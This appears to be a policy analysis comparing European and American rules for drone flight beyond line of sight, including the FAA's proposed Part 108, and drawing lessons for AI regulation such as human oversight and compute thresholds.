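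The quickest route is a declaration under a standard scenario, since the operator needs only an acknowledgement. The shorter wait gives companies a reason to buy a C5 or C6 drone even when another drone would do the job better. American police forces faced a similar choice in 2025, when the FAA approved its standard waiver package in days.

### Performance or paperwork

SORA is intended to be performance-based. It sets a safety target and lets the operator choose whether to meet it with a more reliable drone, a better parachute or a less crowded route. EASA warns that the document "should not be used as a checklist". In the suburban example, the operator can reach the same level of safety with quite different aircraft.

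One argument against the European risk assessment is that operators can end up working on documents instead of drones. EASA scores each safety measure on how well it reduces the risk and on how well the operator has proved it, and the lower score counts. An excellent system with weak evidence therefore scores no higher than a poor one. This is frustrating for a small company with a good design, but without the evidence requirement, regulators would have to rely on manufacturers' own claims about equipment such as parachutes.

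The complaint is stronger at the lower levels, where the operator often just declares that it meets an objective and the authority may never look at the evidence. Careful and careless companies write the same declaration, so the authority learns little from it unless it inspects later. Requiring operators to have evidence ready still has some value, since an operator could lose its authorisation if an inspector asked for the evidence and found none.

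EASA accepted part of the criticism. It reported that after nearly four years of using SORA, operators and national authorities wanted clearer wording and simpler procedures, and it presented version 2.5 as a simplification. It also removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements, which it considered out of proportion to the risk, and instead recommended a vulnerability assessment for operations above level III. This saves small operators work, but it means SORA has no detailed cybersecurity requirement for a level II drone that is kept in a dock and controlled over a network by a pilot in another town.

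Parts of the method are also more prescriptive than its reputation suggests. The guidance for ARC-b names particular kinds of receiver and a descent to 60 feet, and the guidance for ARC-c suggests a minimum speed of 50 knots and a minimum turning rate. The risk ratios officially take precedence over these details. But proving a ratio requires a simulation with a model of local air traffic, while a company can show with a stopwatch that its drone descends to 60 feet in a minute. Most small operators will probably choose the timed descent test and buy drones that pass it.

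## The US proposal for routine flight beyond line of sight, 2021 to 2026

By 2025 a European operator could get permission to fly out of sight through a declaration, a risk assessment or a certificate for approving its own flights. American companies still applied for waivers or set themselves up as small airlines. Since 2021 the FAA has been working on a general rule to replace most of these American approvals. The rule would add to the aviation regulations a Part 108 for flight beyond line of sight and a Part 146 for the data services that keep drones apart.

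### From the advisory committee to a missed deadline

The FAA's advisory committee reported in March 2022, and its most disputed recommendations concerned who gives way at low altitude. Crewed aircraft that broadcast their position would keep priority over drones, but drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that did not. Near structures, in what the committee called shielded areas, drones would have priority over all crewed aircraft.

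The groups representing crewed aviation dissented. AOPA (2025), which sat on the committee, complained that the committee's industry leaders all came from the drone side and often dismissed the pilots' objections. This account comes from the losing side, but the FAA did later propose most of the committee's plan.

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and 16 months from publication to finish the rule. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, so the deadline for the final rule became 7 December 2026. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposal for 14 days of comments on a few topics. On 10 July it sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations.

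The Part 108 rule was still unpublished when Congress's deadline passed. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 8 December that AUVSI, the drone industry's association, had called for immediate publication of both parts because operators "have built their plans around it". AOPA wants the FAA to issue a revised proposal for comment first.

The final text is not public and may differ from the 2025 proposal. The FAA has made large changes between proposal and final rule before, as when it dropped network Remote ID.

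### Aircraft, permits and approved areas

The proposal covers flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load, 24 times the Part 107 weight limit. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, these drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would test each model against industry standards that the FAA accepts, declare that the model complies and write its operating limits. The manufacturer would also have to keep the test data and a record of the design's configuration.

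This would spare a company the type certificate that Matternet needed for its M2, and it might make an approved design cheaper to improve. The drawback is that the FAA would rely more on manufacturers' own testing. The rule's strictness would depend largely on the standards, which industry bodies such as ASTM write and the FAA accepts or rejects.

An operator would need either a permit or a certificate. A permit would last two years and cover one of eight kinds of lower-risk work: package delivery, agriculture, surveying, civic interest (including public safety), training, flight testing, demonstrations and recreation. Each kind would have limits on fleet size and weight. A company with a bigger fleet or heavier or faster drones would need a certificate, which would involve closer FAA review. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a safety management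 system, a training programme that the FAA accepts and validation tests among the requirements for certificate holders.

The FAA would also sort the ground into five categories by population density, with more restrictions in the denser ones. The law firm Pillsbury notes that flights over Categories 4 and 5 would need a certificate. Drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings. According to Flying's *FAA Seeks More Feedback on Consequential Drone Rule* (2026), Category 5 would extend half a mile from any map cell that holds 2,500 people. A circle with that radius covers about 500 acres, even without counting the size of the cell, so one cluster of apartment towers could put a neighbourhood of houses into the top category.

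Population density would affect a drone's radio as well as its flight path. In *Part 108*, the training company Drone U objected to a clause that would ban control links on the unlicensed 2.4 and 5.8 GHz bands in the categories for denser areas. DJI argues in *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone* that the vast majority of drones, including its own, depend on those frequencies. DJI has a commercial interest in the outcome, but a drone for city work would still need a different radio link, whatever its record on the old one.

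Whichever authorisation it held, the operator would also need FAA approval for each area. It would have to submit the boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and the places for take-off, landing and loading, and ensure adequate communications coverage. It could launch only from designated sites with controlled access, which suits a delivery hub or a fenced dock much better than a surveyor working from a roadside van.

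Part 108's reporting rules would fix one weakness of the newest public safety waivers, whose holders don't have to report routine flights. Operators would report each drone's total flight hours, along with unplanned landings, losses of control, flights into unauthorised areas and any damage above $500. This would give the FAA the totals missing from the debate over how often Amazon's drones crash. Helicopter operators and other pilots' groups have asked the agency to make more data public, since the public gains little from figures that only the FAA sees.

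### Certified data services

Part 146 would create a new kind of regulated company, the automated data service provider. Its basic service would be to compare flight plans before take-off, a check that Wing and Zipline already use around Dallas. Providers could also monitor whether each drone keeps to its plan during the flight. The FAA would test and approve providers against industry standards, and providers would have to record software revisions. An operator could buy the service or become its own provider.

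The Experimental Aircraft Association, whose members build and fly light aircraft, warns against expecting too much of drone traffic management. In an analysis reported by General Aviation News (2025), the association called it "strictly a drone-to-drone service" and said it is not compatible with air traffic control technology. The FAA's fact sheet is more optimistic and describes providers that could also separate drones from crewed aircraft.

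The two descriptions seem to concern different services. Comparing flight plans does not help a drone avoid a helicopter that never filed one, but a provider could also run ground receivers or radar and sell the resulting traffic data to several operators. The FAA has already accepted a shared data service of this kind from NUAIR for waiver holders.

### Who supervises the drone

Part 107 puts a named pilot in charge of every flight. Part 108 would instead make the company responsible, through an operations supervisor who is the "final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all its drones. Flight coordinators would oversee individual flights. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need an FAA pilot certificate or a medical certificate. According to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the FAA would also shift responsibility from itself to the operator,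 an interesting approach after the controversy over the aircraft maker Boeing.

| | Part 107 (2016) | Part 108 (proposed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the flight | The pilot | The company, through its operations supervisor |
| Qualification | FAA knowledge test | Company training and a security check |
| What the person does | Watches the drone or relies on an observer beside them, and can always see it | Supervises the flight remotely |
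| Control | Any kind, often sticks | Simple commands by button, knob or touchscreen |
| Drones per person | One | As the manufacturer's instructions and the FAA allow |
| Who vouches for the drone | Nobody, for most flights | The manufacturer |

A coordinator would need five hours' experience on the make and model in the previous 12 months. Duty would be limited to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest before a shift. The Transportation Security Administration would vet staff, in some cases by fingerprint.

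Section 108.810 covers the controls, which it calls "simplified user interaction". The FAA's explanation, quoted by DroneXL, rules out designs that depend on a person steering with a stick, yoke, throttle or hobbyist joystick controller. A coordinator could still use a touchscreen or buttons for simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading. UPS's M2, which has four commands, already works much like this, but most camera drones do not.

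The proposal requires a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, write instructions that let a drone fly with nobody monitoring it, if the FAA accepted them. That flight would be autonomous under the EU definition.

In the same instructions, the manufacturer would state how many drones one coordinator may supervise. It has a commercial reason to choose a high number, because labour is a large part of the cost of a flight. The FAA says it would individually evaluate proposals to fly several drones.

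### The argument over hand control

The FAA gives two main reasons for no longer requiring a pilot. First, nobody is on board to take charge, so drone companies have come to rely on technology rather than human intervention for safety. Second, the FAA says that Part 107 drones depend heavily on "user input and hand flying", so it makes sense to test the person's knowledge. When a drone flies itself, testing the person would do little to show whether the flight is safe, so the FAA would examine the company and the aircraft instead.

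Many operators disagreed. DLA Piper's October 2025 summary of the comments reported warnings that the design rules would remove human intervention as a backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. DJI made the same complaint about drones that people fly with remote controllers, which it says are most drones.

The accident record gives the FAA some support. When Amazon's software cut the motors of an MK30 at 217 feet, the drone had under four seconds to fall, too little time for any pilot to understand the problem and save it with a joystick. In the Arizona crane collisions, a person could have helped by pressing one button to stop the second launch. Avoiding an aeroplane takes only a change of height or heading, which a coordinator could order. Hand flying from a distance also adds a video delay that flying in sight does not have. If the video and the command together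 take half a second, a drone at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 metres before it responds.

But these cases come from delivery, and the objection is much stronger for inspection. An inspector may need to move a drone a metre to the left of an insulator to photograph a crack. A pilot with a camera view and manual control might also find a better emergency landing spot than the software, for instance when the only clear ground is a gap between parked cars. The FAA's reasoning fits these flights poorly because it assumes that the drone flies itself, while many inspection drones are flown by hand from out of sight.

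DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) included a counter-proposal that would keep most of the rule but add a path with lighter requirements for three groups of low-risk flights. A certificated pilot would be responsible for each flight and would fly by hand or along a simple programmed route. This would be a small change for the FAA, since its waivers already allow such flights. The agency could then use evidence to decide the matter, by comparing accident rates for the two kinds of control in similar work.

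The ban on stick control also fits poorly with the FAA's description of the rule as performance-based. A purely performance-based rule would set a limit on accidents and let a manufacturer show that its drone stays below that limit with a pilot's help, rather than exclude a particular means of control. Commercial UAV News observes that older aviation rules regulate equipment as support for the pilot. In Part 108, the equipment does the flying, and the rule limits how a person may control it.

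### Which aircraft a drone would have to detect

Every Part 108 drone outside a shielded area would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Drones flying in Class B or Class C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, or over Category 5 areas would also have to detect non-cooperative aircraft, which do not broadcast their position.

The right-of-way rules roughly follow the same boundaries. A crewed aircraft would keep its priority if it broadcast through ADS-B Out or another FAA-approved electronic conspicuity device. Otherwise, its priority would depend on where it was.

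| Crewed aircraft | Who has priority | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Crewed aircraft | Yes |
| Not broadcasting, in Class B or C airspace | Crewed aircraft | Yes |
| Not broadcasting, over a Category 5 area | Crewed aircraft | Yes |
| Not broadcasting, using an airport or heliport elsewhere | Crewed aircraft | No |
| Not broadcasting, anywhere else | Drone | No |
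| In a shielded area | Drone | No |

The fourth row contains a gap, because a drone near a rural airstrip would have to give way to a landing aeroplane that the proposal does not require it to be able to detect. The proposal also bans drones from interfering with airport traffic patterns, so an operator could meet both duties by planning routes well away from airfields. That works if the map shows every airfield and the aeroplane flies where the planner expects.

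The FAA chose Class B and C airspace because it believes low-flying crewed aircraft near airports are most concentrated there. AOPA replied that the choice is close to backwards. Nearly all aircraft in that airspace must broadcast their position anyway, while gliders, balloons, crop dusters and ultralights mostly fly elsewhere, where broadcasting is often not required.

Both points could be true, because the number of silent aircraft a drone meets depends on the traffic and on the share of it that doesn't broadcast. In an invented example, 100 crewed aircraft a day fly low near a big airport and 2% of them are silent, while ten a day fly low over a similar area of farmland and 40% are silent. The drone would then share the farmland with four silent aircraft a day and the airport area with two. The FAA did not have the real numbers, and in the proposal it asked the public how often aircraft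 fly below 500 feet in controlled airspace with ADS-B Out switched off.

The existing broadcast rule narrows the gap around large cities. Aircraft generally need ADS-B Out within 30 nautical miles of the main Class B airports, an area much wider than the Class B airspace at the low altitudes where drones fly. A drone with only a receiver should therefore detect most of the traffic over an outer suburb of Dallas. The problem is mainly in rural areas, where the proposed rule would not require a better sensor.

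### The designs this would favour

In most places, the cheapest compliant drone would be a highly automated one with an ADS-B receiver, a subscription to a flight-planning service and no camera for spotting other aircraft. Wing's present design is close to this. ASTM's proposed standard for systems that detect only aircraft broadcasting their position would give manufacturers a basis for certification.

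A company that wants to deliver across a dense city centre would need drones with cameras, radar or microphones that can detect aircraft not broadcasting their position. It could fit these sensors to its whole fleet, keep two versions of the drone, or route around the Category 5 areas, though the half-mile margin makes routing around them harder. I expect many delivery firms would start in the suburbs for this reason, and because it is easier to lower a parcel into a suburban garden.

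Amazon and Wing each took a position that suits its own aircraft. According to Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch*, Amazon told the FAA in 2026 that every Part 108 drone needs to detect and avoid birds, kites and other unexpected obstacles, as well as aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Amazon's MK30 already carries cameras, so a general mandate would cost its rivals more than it would cost Amazon. Wing, which relies on ADS-B, opposed mandates to detect non-broadcasting aircraft and argued that the added weight and complexity would not always bring a matching gain in safety. Self-interest doesn't make either argument wrong, but a regulator can't treat either as neutral evidence of what sensors are worth.

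AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains that the proposal would also keep the ban on drones transmitting ADS-B Out, because of the same concern about overloading the frequencies. A pilot who has to yield to a drone would therefore get no ADS-B signal from it on a cockpit display.

### The pilots' case

Pilots object mainly that they cannot give way to drones they can't see. AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. In every case the chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50%, and for drones like those hobbyists fly, it was well under 10%.

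An aeroplane at 120 knots covers about 770 metres in the 12.5 seconds its pilot needs to react. At that distance, a drone 35 cm across spans about 1.6 arcminutes, close to the limit of normal eyesight. A delivery drone 1.5 metres across spans about 7 arcminutes, which is easier to see but still hard to pick out against trees. If the pilot can't see the drone and the drone can't detect the aeroplane, giving one of them priority only determines who is at fault in a collision.

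Current right-of-way rules give balloons and gliders priority because they are the least manoeuvrable aircraft. The new paragraph would give a multirotor, which can stop in midair, priority over a balloon that is not broadcasting its position. AOPA reads the paragraph as overriding everything before it in the regulation. Taken literally, that would include the priority of an aircraft in distress, which the FAA almost certainly did not intend.

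Crop-duster pilots are the most exposed because they work at drone height, often far from any airspace where they must broadcast their position. Their association, NAAA, said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". It welcomed the requirement for anti-collision lights on drones, which it says it had sought for 12 years.

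Helicopter operators object most to the proposal's shielded areas, where drones would need no detect-and-avoid system. These areas lie within 50 feet of power lines, substations, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines, where the FAA expects no crewed aircraft. VAI's *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry's association, counters that helicopters fly more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures and more than 25,000 within 50 feet.

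The second figure is good evidence that the definition describes the airspace inaccurately. It doesn't show how dangerous these areas would be, because the hours are spread over an enormous length of wire and track. A drone operator must also get the infrastructure owner's permission, so a power company can keep its own inspection helicopter away while a drone is working on its line, but it can't keep away a police helicopter or a crop duster. AOPA would accept priority for a few drones working very near the surface, such as one hovering during an inspection, so the two sides are closer to agreement about these areas than about open farmland.

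### The companies' case

Drone companies' first argument is about cost. Commenters told the FAA that equipment for detecting silent aircraft is prohibitively expensive and that nobody has adequately proved that it improves safety. The second argument is based on experience. Diana Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the rule would merely formalise flights the FAA has allowed for years through waivers and exemptions, and that those flights have not caused a rash of accidents.

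That record is more limited than it sounds. Most flights in the FAA's BEYOND programme had observers along the route, and much of the delivery traffic since then has flown around Dallas, where most aircraft broadcast their position. Neither group of flights shows how a drone with only a receiver and no observer would perform in areas with many crop dusters. The police flights under the 2025 waiver are closer to those conditions, but waiver holders don't routinely report flight hours.

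AOPA argues that drone operators, as the newest users of the airspace, should pay to integrate, since owners of crewed aircraft have paid for every earlier equipment rule and still pay into the federal aviation trust fund. The opposing argument is that, if a cheap transmitter worked, fitting one to every private aircraft that doesn't yet broadcast its position would probably cost less in total than fitting every long-range drone with cameras. The US has a little over 200,000 registered private aircraft, by AOPA's count, and many already broadcast, while the FAA expects over a million commercial drones by 2029.

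The two arguments are compatible if the drone companies or the government pay for the transmitters. In comments to AIN, O'Brien, an executive whose company operates a large drone with ADS-B Out, suggested rebates. But a subsidy would not help when a transmitter fails, which is the best reason to have an independent sensor on drones that fly where a failure could put them in front of a helicopter.

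The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but rejected it as too costly. Instead it planned a cheap, portable device that pilots could carry "solely to retain right-of-way" over a drone, as quoted in AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. The agency has tried a voluntary beacon before, and nobody built it. Losing priority to drones would give pilots a stronger reason to buy one, but a manufacturer would still have to sell it. Until then, pilots of aircraft without electrical systems would have little practical way to keep priority when flying over open country.

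### What the FAA heard, and what it asked

The FAA reported about 3,100 comments on the proposal, but the official record linked from the FAA (2025) notice shows 1,025,014. The lower figure fits the docket better, since a memo filed in mid-January 2026 is document number 3130. The higher figure may be an error or a count of bulk submissions.

In its January notice, the FAA acknowledged that many commenters saw practical problems in making crewed aircraft yield to drones, and that varying the rule by location would confuse people. It reported wide support for ADS-B or cheaper devices, and said some commenters considered compulsory devices the only workable answer. It said a "smaller subset" opposed more equipment for crewed aircraft and preferred detect-and-avoid requirements, "without offering solutions" to the practical problems others had raised.

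The last remark seems unfair to AOPA, which did propose a solution in its October letter. It would keep the current right-of-way rules and require drones to detect all aircraft in all airspace. The FAA may think that too expensive, but it addresses the complaint about confusion better than the FAA's draft did.

In the notice, the FAA then asked seven questions, all about devices that make crewed aircraft detectable. They included which devices already existed, how soon others could reach the market, whether they could keep a pilot anonymous and whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working. The agency did not ask how well drones can find aircraft that are not using such devices, or what that would cost. The questions suggest that the FAA was leaning towards making more crewed aircraft detectable, though it promised to consider the earlier comments too.

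The new comments mostly repeated the earlier disagreement. ALPA, the airline pilots' union, strongly opposed any shift of responsibility from drone operators to pilots. AUVSI asked for a "layered" approach to avoidance that combines equipment and procedures, a position broad enough to fit the views of both Amazon and Wing. A month later, GAO said the FAA's planning for avoidance and communication between drones and crewed aircraft had gaps.

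### Would area approvals become waivers again?

Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes permission under the new rule as not tied to particular places. That is true of the permit or certificate itself, but according to the FAA's fact sheet, every operator must get approval for the area where it intends to fly, which seems much like the old system.

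The FAA would have less to judge under Part 108 than it does for a waiver. A waiver applicant has to argue the whole safety case, including why its sensors are good enough, with no published threshold to meet. Under Part 108, the manufacturer would already have declared the drone compliant, the rule would specify which aircraft it must detect, and the population map would determine most of the ground restrictions. The FAA would still have to judge the local hazards, the radio coverage and the number of flights. An official could check those against a list in an afternoon, much as the FAA now approves standard police applications in days.

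Whether it would work like that depends on the FAA's staff and how much discretion they use. The fact sheet promises prompt decisions on permits but sets no time limit for decisions on areas. Even short delays would add up for a delivery company that opens many sites. Europe's light operator certificate avoids the problem, but the fact sheet describes no equivalent, even for companies with a full certificate and a safety management system. Since the FAA would already rely on such a company to train its own staff, letting it add sites within approved limits would be a small further step.

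Delivery companies save the most money by flying several drones per coordinator, but proposals to do this would still need individual review.

### Small firms

DroneXL doubted that an average drone user could manage the paperwork. A one-person surveying business that now flies a camera drone under a Part 107 waiver would need an accepted aircraft without stick control, a secure launch site, approval for each area, security vetting, written cybersecurity and physical security policies, and flight records. It might also have to pay a data service provider, because a surveyor, unlike Amazon or Wing, could not realistically become its own provider.

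Some of the changes would help small companies. They would not have to write a safety case from scratch, a task that defeated many waiver applicants, and their staff would not need pilot certificates. DroneLife points out that a Part 107 waiver is in one person's name, which makes that employee personally responsible for the company's flights, whereas Part 108 would move that responsibility to the company. Smaller operators with permits would also be exempt from the safety management system that certificate holders need.

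The manufacturer's costs matter more in the end. Testing a model against the standards costs about the same whether the company sells 50 or 50,000, so the testing cost per drone falls with volume. Small operators would benefit if a mass-market maker sold a compliant survey drone at near today's prices. If only delivery firms and a few specialist makers did the testing, surveyors might be unable to afford a compliant drone.

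The timing would hurt such a firm most, because the proposal would also stop new waivers for flight beyond line of sight under Part 107. A company whose waiver ran out before a suitable aircraft reached the market would have to go back to flying within sight. The 2025 proposal gave waiver holders no way to carry their safety records over into the new system. Industry groups asked the FAA to add one, and AUVSI raised the transition again on the day the deadline passed.

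## What the drone record suggests for AI regulation

People who think regulation holds back useful inventions have cited drones as an example, as have people who think the right rules make inventions safer. The same dispute now surrounds AI laws, several of which use methods already tried in drone regulation. They require a person to supervise the system, apply only above a numerical threshold, or require a company to provide evidence before it may proceed.

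### Permission first, or problems first

Permissionless innovation is the idea that people should be free to try a new technology by default, and that courts and regulators should deal with harms as they appear. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the term. American critics of the FAA pointed to Japan. *Japan's Drone Opportunity*, from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that Japan has used drones for spraying since the 1980s and treats 40% of its rice crop with them. In *The Japanese Impact on Global Drone Policy and Law*, Sheets called the United States a laggard and urged it to learn from Japan.

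Rice spraying is good evidence that drones could do useful work decades before the FAA had a rule for them. It is weaker evidence about cities, because few people are beneath a drone over a paddy field. The Hudson article mentions a drone carrying radioactive material that came down on the Japanese prime minister's house, after which some people wanted very tight regulation or a ban. An industry that starts without permission can lose its freedom through one incident like that. AI companies may be in a similar position. In September 2026, the American campaign group ARI and its allies asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, citing a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents (ARI, 2026).

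Supporters of licensing want a regulator to approve a product before anyone uses it. They argue that some harms are too large to correct afterwards, and that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once called for licences for the most powerful models. Policy then moved towards safety frameworks that companies write and publish themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois.

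The drone record partly supports both sides of the licensing debate. Police drones that relied on low altitude and a radio receiver were technically possible years before the FAA let them fly without observers, a delay of the kind critics of licensing predict. But neither the US nor the EU let commercial drones fly wherever their owners liked, so nobody knows how many collisions the delay prevented.

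Nakamura and Kajikawa (2018), in *Regulation and innovation*, looked for a middle ground between the two positions. They used STAMP, a method of accident analysis that treats safety as a problem of control, to consider performance-based rules for small drones. In STAMP, each level of a system, from the regulator down to the drone's software, sets limits for the level below and needs information back from it. An accident can happen because a level failed to enforce a limit, even if no part broke. In a report on the wider research project, Nakamura described the aim as making rules more flexible without reducing the safety of bystanders.

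STAMP helps explain what went wrong with waivers. The FAA set conditions for each operator but collected little information about what happened afterwards. An inspector can check a prescriptive rule without that information, for example by seeing whether a required observer is present, but nobody can tell whether an operator meets the risk limit in a performance-based rule without data on flights and failures.

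Risk-based rules can still differ in how much they burden companies. Mondaq's *Navigating the Skies* finds that the US, the EU and Japan all scale their requirements to risk, but that Japan makes it harder for start-ups by requiring prior approval from several agencies. This comparison is based on the text of the rules, not on data about companies or accidents. Sasaki, Suzuki and Sumita (2021), in *Risk-Based Approach in EASA and Implications for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Regulations*, add that drone rules have to fit the safety standards for crewed aircraft. AI rules mostly have no such older standards to fit, except in industries like aviation.

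### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have already had to decide how to handle software that learns from data. For conventional flight software, engineers write down what the program must do, link each piece of code to one of those requirements, and test it. Engineers can't follow this process with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training examples and no single number inside it corresponds to a requirement. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that such behaviour is hard to describe fully in the usual way.

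The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, for example, looks up its manoeuvres in very large tables, as does the related ACAS sXu program for small drones. Engineers have proposed replacing the tables with neural networks, which need far less memory. But a network can give a bad answer in a situation that falls between two where it gave good ones. One proposal therefore keeps part of the tables as a backup for situations where engineers can't verify the network.

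Caution of this kind slowed the adoption of machine learning in aircraft. Gupta (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, summarises a report by Will Hunt that uses aviation as a case study in adopting AI safety standards and describes a measured approach that begins with less critical uses. This approach kept poorly understood software away from the controls. It may also have had a downside, since EASA itself accepts that some AI applications bring safety gains that conventional methods can't.

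Using a camera to spot a glider that isn't broadcasting its position is a typical machine learning task, while reading an ADS-B broadcast needs only ordinary software. If regulators find learned software harder to approve, drone makers have another reason to rely on a receiver alone instead of adding a camera. Nobody has shown that this has affected drone designs, and a receiver alone would be lighter and cheaper anyway.

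The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. An engineer can test a fixed network once, but evidence about a changing one goes out of date. The roadmap is a plan and creates no new duties for manufacturers.

Europe has gone further towards making rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on advanced automation, for systems whose user may be far away or absent during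 the operation. EASA excludes autonomous drones from the open category because it has no system for verifying them, and this guidance could become the start of one. ED-324, the industry standard for building machine learning into aircraft equipment, was still a draft in November 2026, with publication planned for 31 December, according to a reference in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026).

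### How the AI Act treats drones

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that keeps a drone safe can be high-risk, but most of the Act's duties don't apply to it directly, because the Act lists EU aviation law, for unmanned aircraft and their parts, among the product laws that keep their own procedures. Article 108 amends the aviation law so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's 2025 proposal is part of that work. Drone makers therefore deal with aviation authorities, and the AI Act's duties reach them only through aviation rules.

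An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. On a plain reading, obstacle avoidance software could therefore be high-risk in a class C2 drone, which an independent body has to examine, but not in a class C0 drone, whose maker can declare compliance alone. Class C0 ends at 250 grams, so a weight limit that a task force derived from calculations about falling objects would also help decide which drones carry high-risk AI.

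### Human observers and human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, avoid trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. This is more demanding than the American line-of-sight rule, which requires somebody to watch the drone but sets no requirements for the drone itself. But Article 14 doesn't state how often the overseer must catch an error. The European standard on human oversight could make the duty more precise. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists that standard as a working draft in January 2026.

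Drone observers are an example of what can happen without that number. The FAA accepted them without measuring how many aircraft they spotted, while developers had to prove that sensors worked. The observers were therefore partly a substitute for engineering that the FAA had no way to approve.

Human overseers do sometimes add safety, depending on how much time they have to act and whether they know something the software doesn't. Anyone who noticed that the first Amazon drone had vanished near the Arizona crane had several minutes to hold back the second, but no overseer could have saved the drones whose motors cut out seconds before they hit the ground.

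Both conditions vary a lot among AI systems. A benefits officer reviewing a claim that a model has flagged as fraud may have days to decide and can phone the claimant. An engineer who must approve every command an AI agent runs on a computer is in a much worse position. If the agent issues 300 commands an hour and each takes 20 seconds to understand, an hour of the agent's work needs 100 minutes of review. The engineer will have to sample the commands or approve them unread, and most of the protection will come from whatever automatic checks the company has built. Regulators will learn more about the system's safety by examining those checks than by confirming that an engineer approves the commands.

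In its 2026 paper, EASA similarly warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

It would be better to measure the person's performance as well as the machine's, as the FAA-funded flight tests of 137 pilots did. An AI company could plant known errors among a system's outputs and count how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 60%, the 40% they missed would be analogous to the risk ratio of a detect-and-avoid system. The company could then replace a reviewer with software that caught more errors, much as UPS asked to replace its observers with radar.

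This only works where an error is clear. An approaching aeroplane is either there or not, but officials deciding an asylum claim have to weigh things on which reasonable people differ. An official is also responsible for the decision and can reconsider it. These are good reasons to require a person even if the person makes more mistakes than the model, and the requirement should rest on them rather than on an assumption that the person prevents errors.

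Regulators could also make the opposite mistake. The FAA's 2025 proposal would prohibit steering a drone by hand before the agency has compared the accident rates of hand-flown and automated drones doing the same work.

### 250 grams and 10²⁶ operations

AI laws often apply above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, which its provider must then assess and reduce. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations and requires their developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that SB 53 and New York's law both add a revenue test for the heavier duties.

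A compute threshold has some of the appeal of the 250-gram line because it is a single number, applies before any harm occurs, and spares small developers. But an inspector can weigh a drone, whereas AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

The larger difference is that the relation between compute and what a model can do changes over time, while the relation between a drone's mass and the harm it can cause stays fixed. A drone of a given shape and weight hits the ground as hard in 2026 as it did in 2015, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ two years later, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

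Something like this has happened in AI. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10²⁶ threshold could miss strong models. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, observed that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest could still exceed the threshold.

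None of this shows that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. DJI's 199-gram drone for Japan was good evidence of a rule's effect because the company sold the same drone 50 grams heavier elsewhere, but there is no similar comparison for Anthropic's models. Anthropic attributes their small size to its training efficiency, and since June it has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect it more than most other developers. SB 53's duties are also mild, so a company would have little reason to accept a weaker model to escape them. A cluster of models just under the limit, for example, would be evidence of avoidance.

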